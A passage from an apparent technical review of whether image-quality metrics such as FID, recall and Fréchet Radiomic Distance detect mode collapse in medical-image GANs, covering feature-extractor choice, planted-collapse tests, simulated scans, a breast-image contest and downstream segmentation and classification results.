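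Separation alone doesn't guarantee a large effect, though. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, showed that FID is a sum of contributions from different directions in feature space:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \sum_k \mathrm{FID}(w_k)$$

where the $w_k$ are perpendicular directions, as many as there are features. When they compared images from a text-to-image generator with photographs, a single direction out of 2,048 carried 24% of the FID. It ran roughly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object. Losing a group that differs only along a minor direction would barely change such a total.

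A poor score can also have a different cause than people suspect. Researchers introduced a version of FID for protein structures to detect collapse onto easily folded shapes, and partly attributed generated proteins' poor scores to missing beta sheets, a common structural element. Lee and Kim later found that the direction in feature space separating beta sheets from the main alternative accounted for little of the FID distance.

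### What Inception learned from photographs

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) points out that Inception's 2,048 features are one simple calculation away from its category scores. Training did not favor keeping information that doesn't help classify images. ImageNet has no category for people, and in generated portraits FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where the network detected objects such as bow ties and seat belts.

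FID can fall without any image improving. Discarding generated images until their mix of top ImageNet categories matched that of the real photographs lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. When the distance was computed with features from SwAV or CLIP, which were not trained on ImageNet's category labels, it fell by at most 3%.

This confirms that Inception features are closely tied to photographic categories, but they could still separate groups of scans, because medical images also contain edges and textures. Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*. They measured how far new scans lay from the average features of a reference set containing one kind of scan. The table shows the AUC for using this distance to tell new scans of the reference kind from scans of a different kind, where guessing gives 0.5. RadImageNet is the annotated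 collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images from which RadioDINO learned.

| Groups to separate | ImageNet features | RadImageNet features | Hand-crafted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI from two scanner manufacturers | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Two types of brain MRI | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| MRI and CT of the lower spine | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MRI and CT of the abdomen | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

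ImageNet features separated MRI from CT well, but neither they nor RadImageNet features could separate scans from the two scanner manufacturers. A metric using either set of features might therefore fail to detect that a GAN no longer produces images like one manufacturer's scans. However, the test is cruder than FID because it uses only the distance from an average, and a distinct group can lie close to that average.

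### ImageNet against RadImageNet

The best-known evidence against medical extractors comes from *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (Woodland, Castelo and colleagues, 2023). They trained sixteen StyleGAN2 models, four on each of four datasets: 112,100 chest X-rays, 20 liver CT scans, 750 brain MRI scans and 150 heart MRI scans. For each dataset, they trained one model without augmentation, one with ADA, one with DiffAugment, and one with adaptive pseudo augmentation (APA), the method from *Deceive D* that labels some generated images as real.

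Woodland and colleagues calculated Fréchet distances with eleven feature extractors. They used two versions of each of four network designs, including Inception-v3, with one version trained on ImageNet and the other on RadImageNet. The other three extractors, SwAV, DINO and a Swin Transformer, were trained only on ImageNet.

Five specialists with medical degrees took a visual Turing test for each model. They viewed ten real and ten generated images, judged whether each was real, and rated its realism from 1 to 3. Three radiologists also ranked the chest X-ray models after seeing 35 images from each.

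The disagreement is clearest in the liver results. The realism gap is the average rating of real images minus the average rating of generated images. Lower is better in every column.

| Liver CT model | Realism gap | Distance, ImageNet Inception | Distance, RadImageNet Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAugment | 0.22 | 4.62 | 0.08 |
| ADA | 0.52 | 7.34 | 0.03 |
| No augmentation | 0.68 | 8.72 | 0.07 |
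| APA | 0.82 | 8.07 | 0.04 |

The ImageNet version gave nearly the same ranking as the readers, whereas the RadImageNet version ranked the readers' favourite last. RadImageNet includes about 300,000 CT scans, so a lack of CT training data can't explain this.

On the X-rays, all seven ImageNet extractors ranked DiffAugment first, followed by ADA, no augmentation and APA, as the three radiologists did. The Inception extractor trained on RadImageNet ranked the model without augmentation first, although a thoracic radiologist found several obviously distorted X-rays among that model's images. This failure counts less against RadImageNet because it contains no X-rays. On heart MRI, all seven ImageNet extractors matched the order of the readers' average ratings, but only one of the four RadImageNet extractors did. The other three agreed with the readers only on which model was worst.

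The study's headline statistic is weaker evidence than these rankings. Woodland and colleagues describe the correlation between the SwAV distance and the realism gap as significant, but it was 0.475 with a p-value of 0.064, above their own threshold of 0.05. It also pools models from four datasets. SwAV distances were highest for heart MRI whatever the augmentation, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between datasets. The rankings within each dataset avoid that problem, but each covers only four models, and the seven networks were trained on the same photographs, so they don't provide seven independent results.

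The bigger limitation for detecting mode collapse is that the readers judged realism. They saw only ten generated images per test, so they had little chance of noticing that a rare anatomy was missing. An extractor could agree perfectly with them and still be useless for measuring coverage.

The brain MRI results even hint at an advantage for medical features. Training on this dataset had been unstable, and all four RadImageNet extractors gave the DiffAugment model a distance at least eight times that of any other brain model. The ImageNet-trained Inception network gave it only a slightly higher distance than the others, and readers judged half its images to be real. Woodland and colleagues didn't investigate whether the DiffAugment images had lost variety, which readers could easily have missed, or had a fault too subtle to see.

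Of the augmentation methods the study compared, only DiffAugment significantly improved perceived realism. It reduced the average realism gap by 81%, and readers rated its X-rays and brain scans slightly above the real ones. ADA did not significantly change how well readers could spot generated images, and APA made the images less convincing, even though both methods generally lowered the ImageNet distances for liver and heart. These results do not show which method preserved the most variety.

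### Hand-crafted features

Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), which Konz and colleagues proposed, replaces the neural network with fixed formulas. The software first filters each image to bring out coarse or fine detail. It then calculates statistics of brightness and texture, such as how often two grey levels occur side by side or how long runs of the same grey level are. With every combination of filter and formula, this gives 464 features. The software standardises each feature using its mean and standard deviation in the reference set and computes

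$$\mathrm{FRD} = \log d_F$$

where $d_F$ is the square root of the Fréchet formula used for FID.

These features have known meanings, so a user can see which ones changed. They can also separate some clinically important groups. In the table above, they separated the two scanner manufacturers perfectly. In another test, on breast MRI, the distance from the average healthy breast separated breasts with cancer from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.950.

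FRD also remained stable with as few as ten images. Konz and colleagues suggest that this is because relatively few features dominate the distance. If so, losing a group of images that differs only in the other features would hardly change the score. The formulas also summarise the whole image, and a missing communicating artery affects very few of its pixels.

FRD's other tests give it a smaller advantage:

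- Konz and colleagues compared early and fully trained versions of StyleGAN2 with ADA on four datasets. FRD was better for the fully trained version every time, but so were FID, KID and the RadImageNet distance. Only the CLIP-based distance failed, on breast MRI.
- For image-to-image translation, FRD's average correlation with performance on medical tasks was −0.43, compared with −0.36 for the RadImageNet distance and −0.17 for FID. A negative correlation is desirable here because a lower distance should go with better performance.

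The reported agreement between FRD and radiologists rests on ratings of 90 synthetic mammograms by two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist. Konz and colleagues averaged the ratings for each combination of three datasets and two viewing angles, which left only six data points. FRD's correlation with the ratings was about −0.65, which has a p-value of about 0.16 with six points. FID and the RadImageNet distance were higher for the images that the raters found more realistic. The study also compared all six sets with the same mixed reference set, so part of each distance may reflect how typical that dataset and viewing angle were. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish that FRD agrees with radiologists, and the ratings again concern realism.

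### Networks trained without labels

The features of a network trained to recognise diseases may omit details that aren't useful for that task, just as Inception's features can omit faces. Self-supervised networks, such as SwAV, DINO and its successor DINOv2, learn without labels, for example by producing similar features for different crops of the same image. Their features may therefore retain more of an image's content.

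The largest comparison with human judgement used photographs. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 people on images from 41 generators. FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models whose images people found more convincing. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 resolved the disagreement, while SwAV and CLIP worked less well.

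For medical images, the results depend on which networks are tested. To select groups of GANs, *Beyond a Single Mode* (2025) compared ordinary Inception and ResNet networks, versions fine-tuned on medical images, and SwAV. Fine-tuning didn't help, and the study favoured SwAV. But in Nishankar and colleagues' test, RadioDINO, which was trained on medical images without labels, separated real brain scans from generated ones much better than Inception did. So how a network is trained may matter as much as the images it is trained on.

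*CheXGenBench* makes a similar case for X-rays. Using a DenseNet trained on chest X-rays, five of eleven generators had the same distance, 0.001. Using RadDino, a self-supervised network for chest X-rays, the distances for those five ranged from 54 to 122. RadDino therefore separates the generators, but this doesn't show that it ranks them correctly, and reporting the DenseNet distances to more decimal places might have separated them too.

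CLIP is a riskier choice for scans because its training on captions rewards recognising what a picture shows, and captions seldom describe fine texture. Nishankar and colleagues tested CMMD, a kernel distance computed from CLIP features, and found that it was smaller between real brain MRI and synthetic chest CT (0.664) than between real brain MRI and images from a weak brain MRI generator (0.737). The weak generator's images were a different type of scan from the real ones, but they still showed brains, and FID ranked them closer than the chest CT, as expected.

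Some evidence suggests that the choice of feature extractor hardly matters. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored 24 retinal image generators with seven metrics, using features from Inception, CLIP, DINOv2 and RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. Nearly all the metrics gave similar rankings. RETFound offered no clear benefit and even gave the worst GAN a better score than the next worst.

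However, these 24 generators were versions of three models, at different stages of training or with different numbers of denoising steps. The GAN versions had FIDs ranging from 176 down to 17, so almost any extractor should rank most of them correctly. Seyfarth and colleagues compared 24 chest X-ray diffusion pipelines that differed only in their autoencoders. The rank correlation between the RadImageNet and Inception distances was only 0.447, and a different pipeline scored best on each.

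Seyfarth and colleagues also tested how the choice of extractor affects the detection of known faults in sets of real images. Switching extractors changed whether a metric detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be before it was detected, in 38% of comparisons for CT and 61% for X-rays. With X-rays, ImageNet features were more sensitive to missing modes, and RadImageNet features to changes in brightness. This test is more relevant to mode collapse than agreement with readers is, and it showed no general advantage for extractors trained on medical images.

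Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) found in *HistoFID* that the extractor also changes the scale of the distance. The distance between the same two halves of a collection of real tissue images was 5.9 with one network and 175.2 with another. Dividing a generator's distance by such a real-versus-real distance removed most of the difference in scale, but how much better one generator scored than another still depended on the network. The ratios for two generators were 1.42 and 2.52 with CONCH, a network trained on captioned tissue images, but close to each other with Inception.

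It makes sense to report results from several feature extractors, as *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) does with Inception, Rad-DINO and DINOv3. If the results disagree, the reader at least knows that they depend on the features.

### When developers design the test

A developer can also train an extractor on the dataset used for the generator. A network that has learned to recognise the variants in that dataset is probably the most sensitive to losing one of them. But the developer then designs the test that the generator has to pass. Woodland and colleagues warn that this introduces a bias nobody can measure, and that other researchers can't check the result if the network stays private.

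Training a GAN with the same features that a metric uses can unintentionally improve its score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a GAN whose discriminator started from a network trained on ImageNet. The GAN's FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people judged its images to be worse. Part of the improvement in FID came from ImageNet features leaking from the discriminator into the generated images.

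Some developers now train on the metric deliberately. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) adjusts a medical image generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in a chosen feature space, and finds that extractors suited to the type of scan work best. Training this way may well produce better images, but a low distance in that space is no longer independent evidence of quality or coverage. The evaluation needs a different extractor, ideally a public one chosen before anyone sees the results.

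### A check with real scans

Anyone with labelled scans can test a metric before using it by removing a known group from real data and recalculating the score. For example, if a hospital has angiograms from 1,000 patients and 20% show neither communicating artery, it could remove that 20% and compare the scores before and after.

1. Split the patients at random into two groups of 500, and use one group as the reference set.
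2. Draw 400 scans at random from the other group and score them against the reference set. About 80 will show neither artery.
3. From the same group, take the roughly 400 scans that show at least one artery and score them against the same reference set. Use equal numbers in both steps, because the size of a set can change its score.
4. Repeat with new splits, and compare the change between the two scores with the variation among complete sets of real scans.

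Seyfarth and colleagues used a similar design, with 20 repetitions for most metrics. They counted a fault as detected only if the typical change was in the expected direction, had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and exceeded nearly all the variation between unaltered sets. The direction matters because a score can improve when a rare class disappears, as Deo and colleagues found.

The baseline distance between two sets of real images should come from a single population. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) compared its RadImageNet distances with the distance between two separate collections of real CT scans. This shows whether the synthetic images differ from real ones more than the two collections differ from each other. But it would be a lenient test for collapse, because differences in scanners and patients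 could make the baseline distance larger than the distance caused by losing a disease.

If the score doesn't change, a good score for a GAN is no evidence that the GAN produces scans with neither artery. A clear change shows that the metric can respond when every image is real, but a GAN's other faults may still hide the effect in generated images.

When the score stays the same, the user can train a simple classifier to recognise the missing variant from the features and test it on images from new patients. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain the necessary information, and a different metric may be able to use it. If it fails, another extractor is worth trying.

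## Do the metrics notice when collapse is known to be there?

Deo and colleagues ran this kind of check on the brain angiograms from the first section. They removed the 20% of scans with neither posterior communicating artery, and then also changed the ratio of the two remaining variants from 1:1 to 5:1. All the images were real scans, so a metric sensitive to collapse should have given the altered sets worse scores.

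Distance scores such as FID appeared to improve when a fifth of the anatomy was removed from the image set. The Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, barely changed. Recall, which measures how many real images lie near images in the altered set, detected the loss.

### How a score can improve when anatomy disappears

Removing an anatomical variant from a set of scans can lower its FID. Two sets of scans always differ a little, in contrast or by chance, and the missing variant can happen to offset that difference. This couldn't happen if the set matched the reference exactly, because its FID would already be zero.

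Suppose a single feature averages 0 in scans with at least one artery and 1 in scans with neither, with a variance of 1 in each group. If 20% of the reference scans show neither artery, the reference average is 0.2. The set being tested has the same mix of anatomy, but a slight difference in contrast raises the feature by 0.2 in every image, which gives an FID of 0.04. Removing the scans with neither artery from this set lowers its average to 0.2, matching the reference, and the FID falls to 0.006. Nobody has shown that this happened with the angiograms, but it could easily happen with a GAN because generated images nearly always differ slightly from real ones.

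FID worked much better in the ImageNet experiment from the previous section, where it rose sharply as categories disappeared. *The Fault in Our Metrics* also tested milder faults on the same photographs. The table includes the paper's proposed measure, a form of Chamfer distance that averages the distance from each reference photograph to the nearest one in the altered set. Lower is better for FID and Chamfer distance, and higher is better for recall.

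| Change to a set of 50,000 real photographs | FID | Recall | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.711 | 10.09 |
| 500 of the 1,000 categories removed | 7.80 | 0.558 | 11.23 |
| 900 of the 1,000 categories removed | 35.46 | 0.362 | 12.99 |
| 900 categories cut from 90% to 50% of the set | 7.72 | 0.712 | 10.26 |
| 900 categories cut from 90% to 10% of the set | 26.64 | 0.740 | 11.14 |
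| Only 20,000 different photographs, the rest copies | 1.82 | 0.492 | 10.23 |
| Only 10,000 different photographs, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0 | 10.53 |

Recall falls when categories disappear but not when they become rare. When 900 categories together make up only a tenth of the set, recall is slightly higher than for the unaltered photographs. Deo and colleagues began by removing a variant completely, the kind of collapse that recall detects best.

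FID is sensitive to rarity but hardly at all to copies. Including every photograph five times leaves the means and covariances unchanged, so the small rise in FID to 3.47 comes from having only 10,000 different photographs to represent the collection. Recall's fall to zero is also exaggerated. Recall was computed by drawing a ball around each photograph that reaches its third-nearest neighbour. When a photograph has four identical copies, that neighbour is at distance zero, so the ball has zero radius.

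These were also easy conditions for FID. The sets were huge, and Inception-v3 had learned its features by classifying photographs into these same categories, whereas it had no training in detecting communicating arteries.

The Vendi Score depends just as heavily on whether the features separate the variants. Suppose 1,000 scans have the 40%, 40% and 20% mix, and two scans of the same variant have a similarity of 0.6. If scans of different variants had a similarity of 0.4, dropping the third variant while keeping 1,000 scans would lower the score from 45.7 to 40.5. If that similarity were 0.59, the score would fall only from 32.1 to 31.8. The second result is more likely for a thin artery, which fits what Deo and colleagues found.

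### Segmentation scores, copies and altered tumours

Deo and colleagues also ran a ready-made segmentation program on the angiograms. Its predicted Dice score was 0.907 for the full set, 0.904 without the third variant and 0.901 after the further imbalance. The program outlines each scan separately, so a set that repeated one easily outlined scan 500 times could score higher than the real collection. The small drops are therefore almost no evidence about variety.

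The averages suggest a possible reason for the change in score. If the remaining scans kept their original scores, the removed ones must have averaged about 0.92, so they were slightly easier to outline than the rest. The second change then increased the share of the harder of the two remaining variants. The paper's text and one of its tables differ on which variant became five times as common. Scans with both arteries are probably harder because they contain an extra thin vessel, which would fit the table.

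A different test would be to train a segmentation program on the altered set, which includes no patients missing both arteries, and then measure how well the program outlines the vessels of such patients.

Deo and colleagues tested copying and concluded that common metrics can be misleading about memorisation. A copied training scan is a real scan, so adding it can bring a set closer to the reference, as it did in the test by Nishankar and colleagues. Deo and colleagues also added duplicates of a set's own images. The ImageNet results suggest that FID would largely miss these duplicates.

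The metrics also responded poorly when Deo and colleagues distorted only the tumours in brain MRI scans. A tumour can occupy a small part of a scan, so a change that would alter a surgeon's plan may hardly affect features that describe the whole image. For the same reason, the metrics would probably miss intra-class collapse in which a GAN gave every tumour the same smooth border while the surrounding brains varied normally.

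Metrics based on neighbours can also miss visible distortion. *The Fault in Our Metrics* added visible distortion to 5,000 photographs and compared them with the originals. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every level of distortion, and coverage fell only to 0.99. Each distorted photograph still lay inside the ball around its original.

Deo and colleagues describe FD-infinity and authenticity differently from the original definitions given earlier. Their FD-infinity results are therefore best read as further evidence about FID, and their authenticity results as evidence about copying.

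### GANs trained on simulated scans

In all of these tests, a person chose the fault. In *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, Kelkar and colleagues instead measured the errors that arose when they trained StyleGAN2 on simulated mammogram textures, ultrasound textures and breast slices. Because software had produced the training images, they knew which statistics the GAN should reproduce.

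The GAN did well on basic statistics. It matched the distribution of grey levels, even for ultrasound textures, whose distribution has an unusual shape. It also matched the autocorrelation, which describes how the brightness at one point relates to the brightness at a given distance from it. The images looked realistic, apart from some broken ligaments in the breast slices.

Statistics calculated separately for each image revealed more errors. Ultrasound texture depends on how many tiny reflectors lie in each small region of tissue, and Kelkar and colleagues estimated this number from the images. The average in generated images was close to that in simulated ones for the sparsest tissue (0.70 versus 0.71) but higher for the densest (9.78 versus 7.54).

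The breast slices showed the clearest loss of modes. The ratio of fat to glandular tissue has four peaks in the simulated images, one for each breast type, and the GAN missed or distorted several of them. The training set contained 130,000 slices, but they came from only 1,000 simulated breasts. A type found in 10% of women would therefore account for about 100 of them, which may have made it harder to learn.

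An earlier study by the same group, *Evaluating Procedures for Establishing Generative Adversarial Network-based Stochastic Image Models* (Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues, 2022), is a counterexample because its GANs kept both modes. The group trained three StyleGAN2 models on simulated angiograms, each showing a single vessel that was normally 20 pixels wide. Half the images had an aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel, with an average width of 23, 27 or 33 pixels depending on the model. All three GANs produced aneurysms at about the right rate. Their vessel widths were less accurate when the aneurysms were larger, but FID was about the same for all three.

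The table compares the main errors with FID.

| Training images | What the GAN got wrong | What FID showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram textures, half of them blurred | Missed the blurred half's typical coarseness and complexity | A score similar to those for unmixed textures |
| Ultrasound textures in a 95:5 mixture | Failed to reproduce the 5% texture | One of the higher scores among the ultrasound GANs |
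| Breast slices of four types | Missed or distorted several types | A score that settled normally during training |
| Angiograms, half with an aneurysm | Vessel widths, especially with large aneurysms | About the same score for all three GANs |

The first row is strong evidence against relying on FID. Half the training images belonged to the blurred mode, so the loss was far larger than the loss of a rare disease would be. Kelkar and colleagues used 10,000 generated images and calculated a baseline from two simulated sets, so a small sample can't explain FID's failure.

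They also found that FID could settle while a more relevant statistic was still changing erratically. With the breast slices, the match between the real and generated fat-to-gland ratios never settled as FID did. A developer who kept the version with the lowest FID could easily end up with a worse mix of breast types than an earlier version had.

Reducing a relevant statistic to one number can hide the loss of a rare mode. The ultrasound GAN that lost the 5% texture had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence of any ultrasound GAN on the texture statistic, which would normally mean the best match. Dropping a fully distinct 5% mode adds only about 0.018 to a divergence that can reach 0.693. The missing texture was obvious only on a logarithmic plot of the whole distribution. This GAN's FID was relatively high, but that could have had many other causes.

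### The breast image contest

The contest reported by Deshpande and colleagues extended this approach to generators built by many teams. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) ran it, and staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) co-wrote the report. Entrants had to submit a generator that could make 10,000 images within 12 hours on one graphics processor. The 108,000 training images, with 15 slices from each simulated breast, represented about 7,200 breasts, far more than in Kelkar and colleagues' study.

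The organisers first excluded any entry with an FID above 30 or with memorised images. To detect memorisation, they scored from 0 to 1 how closely the boundary between fatty and glandular tissue in each generated image matched the boundary in every training image. They counted any score above 0.9 as a copy. They set this limit by comparing 3,000 training images with the rest, so it reflected how similar two different slices can be. Of the twelve entries, two failed on FID alone, one failed both tests, and nine went on to the ranking.

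The ranking used more than 3,400 features that describe texture, shape, ligament structure and the balance of tissues. The organisers kept these secret so that nobody could tune a generator to them, and gave entrants a simpler score based on nine features. The final score involved several steps:

1. The software reduced the features of each image to the ten combinations that varied most in the training data.
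2. It picked random pairs of training images and measured how different the two images in each pair were.
3. It did the same for pairs made up of one training image and one generated image.
4. It compared the two sets of differences using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A smaller gap earned a better rank.

The organisers' ranking of the nine ranked entries had little relation to the ranking by FID. That alone doesn't show which ranking was better, because the organisers' score also depends on their choice of features. The known shares of the four breast types (10% each for fatty and dense breasts, 40% each for the two intermediate types) provide a partial check. The last column shows the share of images that would have to change type to match the known shares, calculated from the published shares.

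| Final rank | Type of generator | Fatty | Dense | Images that would have to change type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffusion | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 (joint) | GAN | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 (joint) | GAN | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | Diffusion–GAN hybrid | 3% | 12% | 17% |
| 5 | GAN | 9% | 17% | 7% |
| 6 | Diffusion | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| 7 | GAN | 11% | 9% | 1% |
| 8 | GAN | 11% | 11% | 5% |
| 9 | GAN | 14% | 4% | 6% |

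The top three entries did well on this check, but the entry with the worst mix came fourth, ahead of one whose mix was almost perfect. The organisers' score may have given rare types too little weight. If a generator never made dense breasts but was otherwise perfect, the share of mixed pairs in which both images show the same type would rise only from 34% to 37%. If the difference between two images depended only on whether they showed the same type, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic could rise by at most 0.03.

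The fourth-placed entry also ranked first on the fat-to-gland ratio, the quantity that defines the breast types, although only 3% of its images showed fatty breasts. The classifier that sorted the images might have mislabelled malformed breasts, or the ratio score might have been insensitive to rare types. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a generator that gets one type right and the others badly wrong from one that is mediocre at all of them.

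They tested diversity separately by averaging thousands of images from each generator. In the simulated breasts, almost any tissue can appear in any position, so the average of many real slices is nearly uniform. If a generator keeps putting the same tissue in the same place, a pattern remains in the average. Only the winner and the sixth-placed entry matched the training data on this test, and the sixth-placed entry generated far too few dense breasts. The test therefore missed the loss of most of a breast type, but it did detect a lack of variety in one of the runners-up, which had generated breast types in the correct proportions.

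The FID limit of 30 excluded some obviously unrealistic images, but two entries passed even though nearly half their images were upside down. Deshpande and colleagues think augmentation with rotated images probably caused this. A moderate FID can't rule out even very common faults like this one, which a person would notice after viewing a few images.

### From planted collapse to trained GANs

Removing scans from a real collection reduces its coverage but leaves the remaining scans real, so it is a good way to find out whether a metric responds to lost coverage or ignores it. Salvy and colleagues, for instance, used a mode-dropping test on small photographs to verify that fidelity metrics don't capture coverage. A fidelity score that fell in this test would not be measuring fidelity alone, because all the remaining photographs were real.

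A metric that passes such a test can still fail on a GAN. Removing half the ImageNet categories raised FID from 0.76 to 7.80, which was easy to detect because the starting score was low. The breast contest accepted generators with FIDs of up to 30. At that level, ordinary differences in texture or sharpness could easily hide a seven-point rise, or reverse it, as in the one-feature example.

Collapse that arises in training also looks different from a deleted class. Kelkar and colleagues' GANs merged or distorted some modes, and some contest entries repeated the same ligaments across images that otherwise varied. Deleting one labelled variant reproduces almost none of this. Deo and colleagues also used a 5:1 imbalance, which is closer to the contest entries that produced too few images of some breast types, but the images in it are still flawless.

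Simulated training data avoids that problem, since the GAN produces its own mixture of faults and the correct statistics are known, but it isn't very realistic. The ultrasound images contain only texture, each angiogram has one vessel, and the breast slices in the contest have four kinds of tissue. Kelkar and colleagues also tested only StyleGAN2, and published no repeated training runs to show how much its losses vary by chance.

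A useful test would be to create collapse deliberately in a GAN's own output. A researcher could label generated angiograms by the number of communicating arteries, delete those with none and recalculate every metric with the same number of images as before. The remaining images would keep the GAN's usual blur and artefacts, so the test would show whether a metric can detect the missing anatomy despite these flaws. It would work only if the GAN had produced that variant, and an expert would have to check the labels, since a blurred artery can look like an absent one.

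## Do the scores predict whether synthetic images help train medical models?

Developers mostly make synthetic scans to train other models, so they want a score that predicts which images will help. FID can usually identify the worst generators, but it ranks the rest poorly. In one recent study, its ranking of them was almost the reverse of how useful their images were for training. Few studies have tested whether recall or coverage predicts usefulness.

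### Three ways to test images with a medical program

Researchers use a downstream task to test synthetic images in three ways:

- They train a program only on synthetic images and test it on real patients.
- They add synthetic images to a real training set and measure whether the program improves on real patients.
- They take an existing program that learned from real scans and run it on the synthetic images.

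Mode collapse should do the most harm when a model trains only on synthetic images, because the training data then lacks any anatomy the GAN leaves out. If the training data also includes real scans, they supply the missing anatomy, so mode collapse may do no visible harm. Running an existing model on the synthetic images hardly tests their variety, which is why the results of the segmentation test by Deo and colleagues barely changed when anatomy was missing.

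Some evidence for this pattern comes from time series, both medical and non-medical. *Augmenting Physiological Time Series Data* (2019), a study of sleep apnoea detection, predicts that under mode collapse a classifier trained on real data will still do well on synthetic data, while one trained on synthetic data will do much worse on real data. It also averages the two results, which would hide the gap that suggests collapse. *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) simulated collapse by replacing every sample in a class with the class average. Training on the altered data and testing on real data revealed the change in most datasets. Training on real data and testing on the altered data gave inconsistent results, because an average sample often still resembled its class. The simulated collapse was total within each class, which is much easier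 to detect than the loss of one rare anatomy.

A model trained on synthetic data can perform well on real data even if the synthetic data lack rare anatomy. *Exploring the Landscape for Generative Sequence Models for Specialized Data Synthesis* (2024) therefore goes too far, where rare anatomy is concerned, in treating good performance on real data as a sign that the synthetic data contain the essential patterns. Suppose a segmentation program trains on angiograms from a GAN that always generates at least one of the two communicating arteries. On real patients, its Dice score is 0.90 for those with at least one of the arteries and 0.80 for those with neither. If 20% of the test patients have neither, the average is 0.88. If only 1% have neither, the average is 0.899, and nobody would notice the problem without a separate score for that group.

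### The 2021 benchmark

In *GANs for Medical Image Synthesis*, an early and influential comparison, Skandarani, Jodoin and Lalande (2021) used the strictest of these tests. They trained six types of GAN on heart MRI (1,902 slices from 100 patients), liver CT (4,159 slices from 20 scans) and 54 retinal photographs. Their wide search for good training settings took about 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and they kept the version of each GAN with the best FID. Each GAN then generated 10,000 images with outlines of the heart, liver or optic disc. They trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on each set and tested it on real images.

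| Training images | Heart FID | Heart Dice | Liver FID | Liver Dice | Retina FID | Retina Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.89 | – | 0.72 | – | 0.83 |
| StyleGAN | 24.74 | 0.87 | 29.06 | 0.36 | 23.72 | 0.80 |
| SPADE | 41.54 | 0.86 | 47.62 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| LSGAN | 59.65 | 0.39 | 56.82 | 0.15 | 78.61 | 0.20 |
| DCGAN | 60.12 | 0.30 | 56.41 | 0.14 | 91.34 | 0.29 |
| HingeGAN | 61.00 | 0.63 | 67.69 | 0.15 | 78.61 | 0.69 |
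| WGAN | 74.30 | 0.70 | 73.11 | 0.16 | 62.12 | 0.72 |

On all three datasets, the two GANs with the best FIDs, StyleGAN and SPADE, were also the two most useful for training. FID was an unreliable guide to the usefulness of the other four. On heart MRI, WGAN had the worst FID of the six but a Dice score of 0.70, while DCGAN had a better FID and a Dice score of only 0.30. On the retina dataset, LSGAN and HingeGAN had Dice scores of 0.20 and 0.69 but exactly the same FID, which could be a typing error.

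The liver results are the most striking, because StyleGAN had a much better FID than SPADE but a much worse Dice score. The difference in Dice score may come from the liver outlines rather than the scans. StyleGAN had to generate each liver and its outline together, while SPADE started from an outline and filled in the scan. If StyleGAN's outlines fitted its livers badly, the U-Net would have been trained on incorrect outlines, and an FID calculated only from the scans could not detect this.

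SPADE's retinal FID of 1.09 looks too good, and Skandarani and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the 54 training images. The segmentation test could not have detected this either, because a U-Net trained on copies of the real images should do about as well as one trained on the originals. The two Dice scores in that test were 0.82 and 0.83.

They also compared the features of real and generated images using UMAP, which draws a two-dimensional map with similar images close together. With Inception features, the maps for DCGAN and StyleGAN looked much the same. With features from a U-Net trained on the real images, StyleGAN's images still followed the distribution of the real ones but DCGAN's did not, which Skandarani and colleagues call a clear case of mode collapse. This is unusually direct evidence that Inception features can hide collapse in a medical GAN, but it depends on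 reading a plot by eye, and UMAP can distort distances. Some of the difference may also come from poor fidelity rather than collapse.

Adding GAN images to the real ones worked about as well as ordinary augmentation with flips, shifts and rotations. Either approach raised the Dice score from 0.89 to 0.90 on heart MRI and from 0.83 to 0.84 on the retina. On the liver, the real images alone did best, at 0.72, compared with 0.71 with GAN images and 0.70 with ordinary augmentation. SPADE and StyleGAN both gave 0.71, so testing only the combined training sets would not have shown that SPADE's liver images were far more useful on their own.

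### When better scores went with worse classifiers

The GANs in that benchmark are now old, but newer ones have not made FID more reliable. Wu and colleagues also used the 24 retinal image generators they had scored with seven metrics to make training images for medical models. In the largest experiment, the real training set had 2,616 retinal photographs with signs of glaucoma serious enough for referral and 78,537 without. They trained StyleGAN3 on the glaucoma photographs and saved ten versions during training. Each version generated 75,921 more glaucoma images to balance the classes. Wu and colleagues then trained two types of classifier on each combined set of real and synthetic images and averaged their F1 scores, which are high when a classifier finds most glaucoma cases with few false alarms.

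They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. A perfect metric would have a τ of −1, because a lower distance would always go with a higher F1 score. For StyleGAN3, all seven metrics had a τ between 0.64 and 0.69. Ten versions make 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.69 means that in about 38 of them the version with the worse metric score produced the better classifiers.

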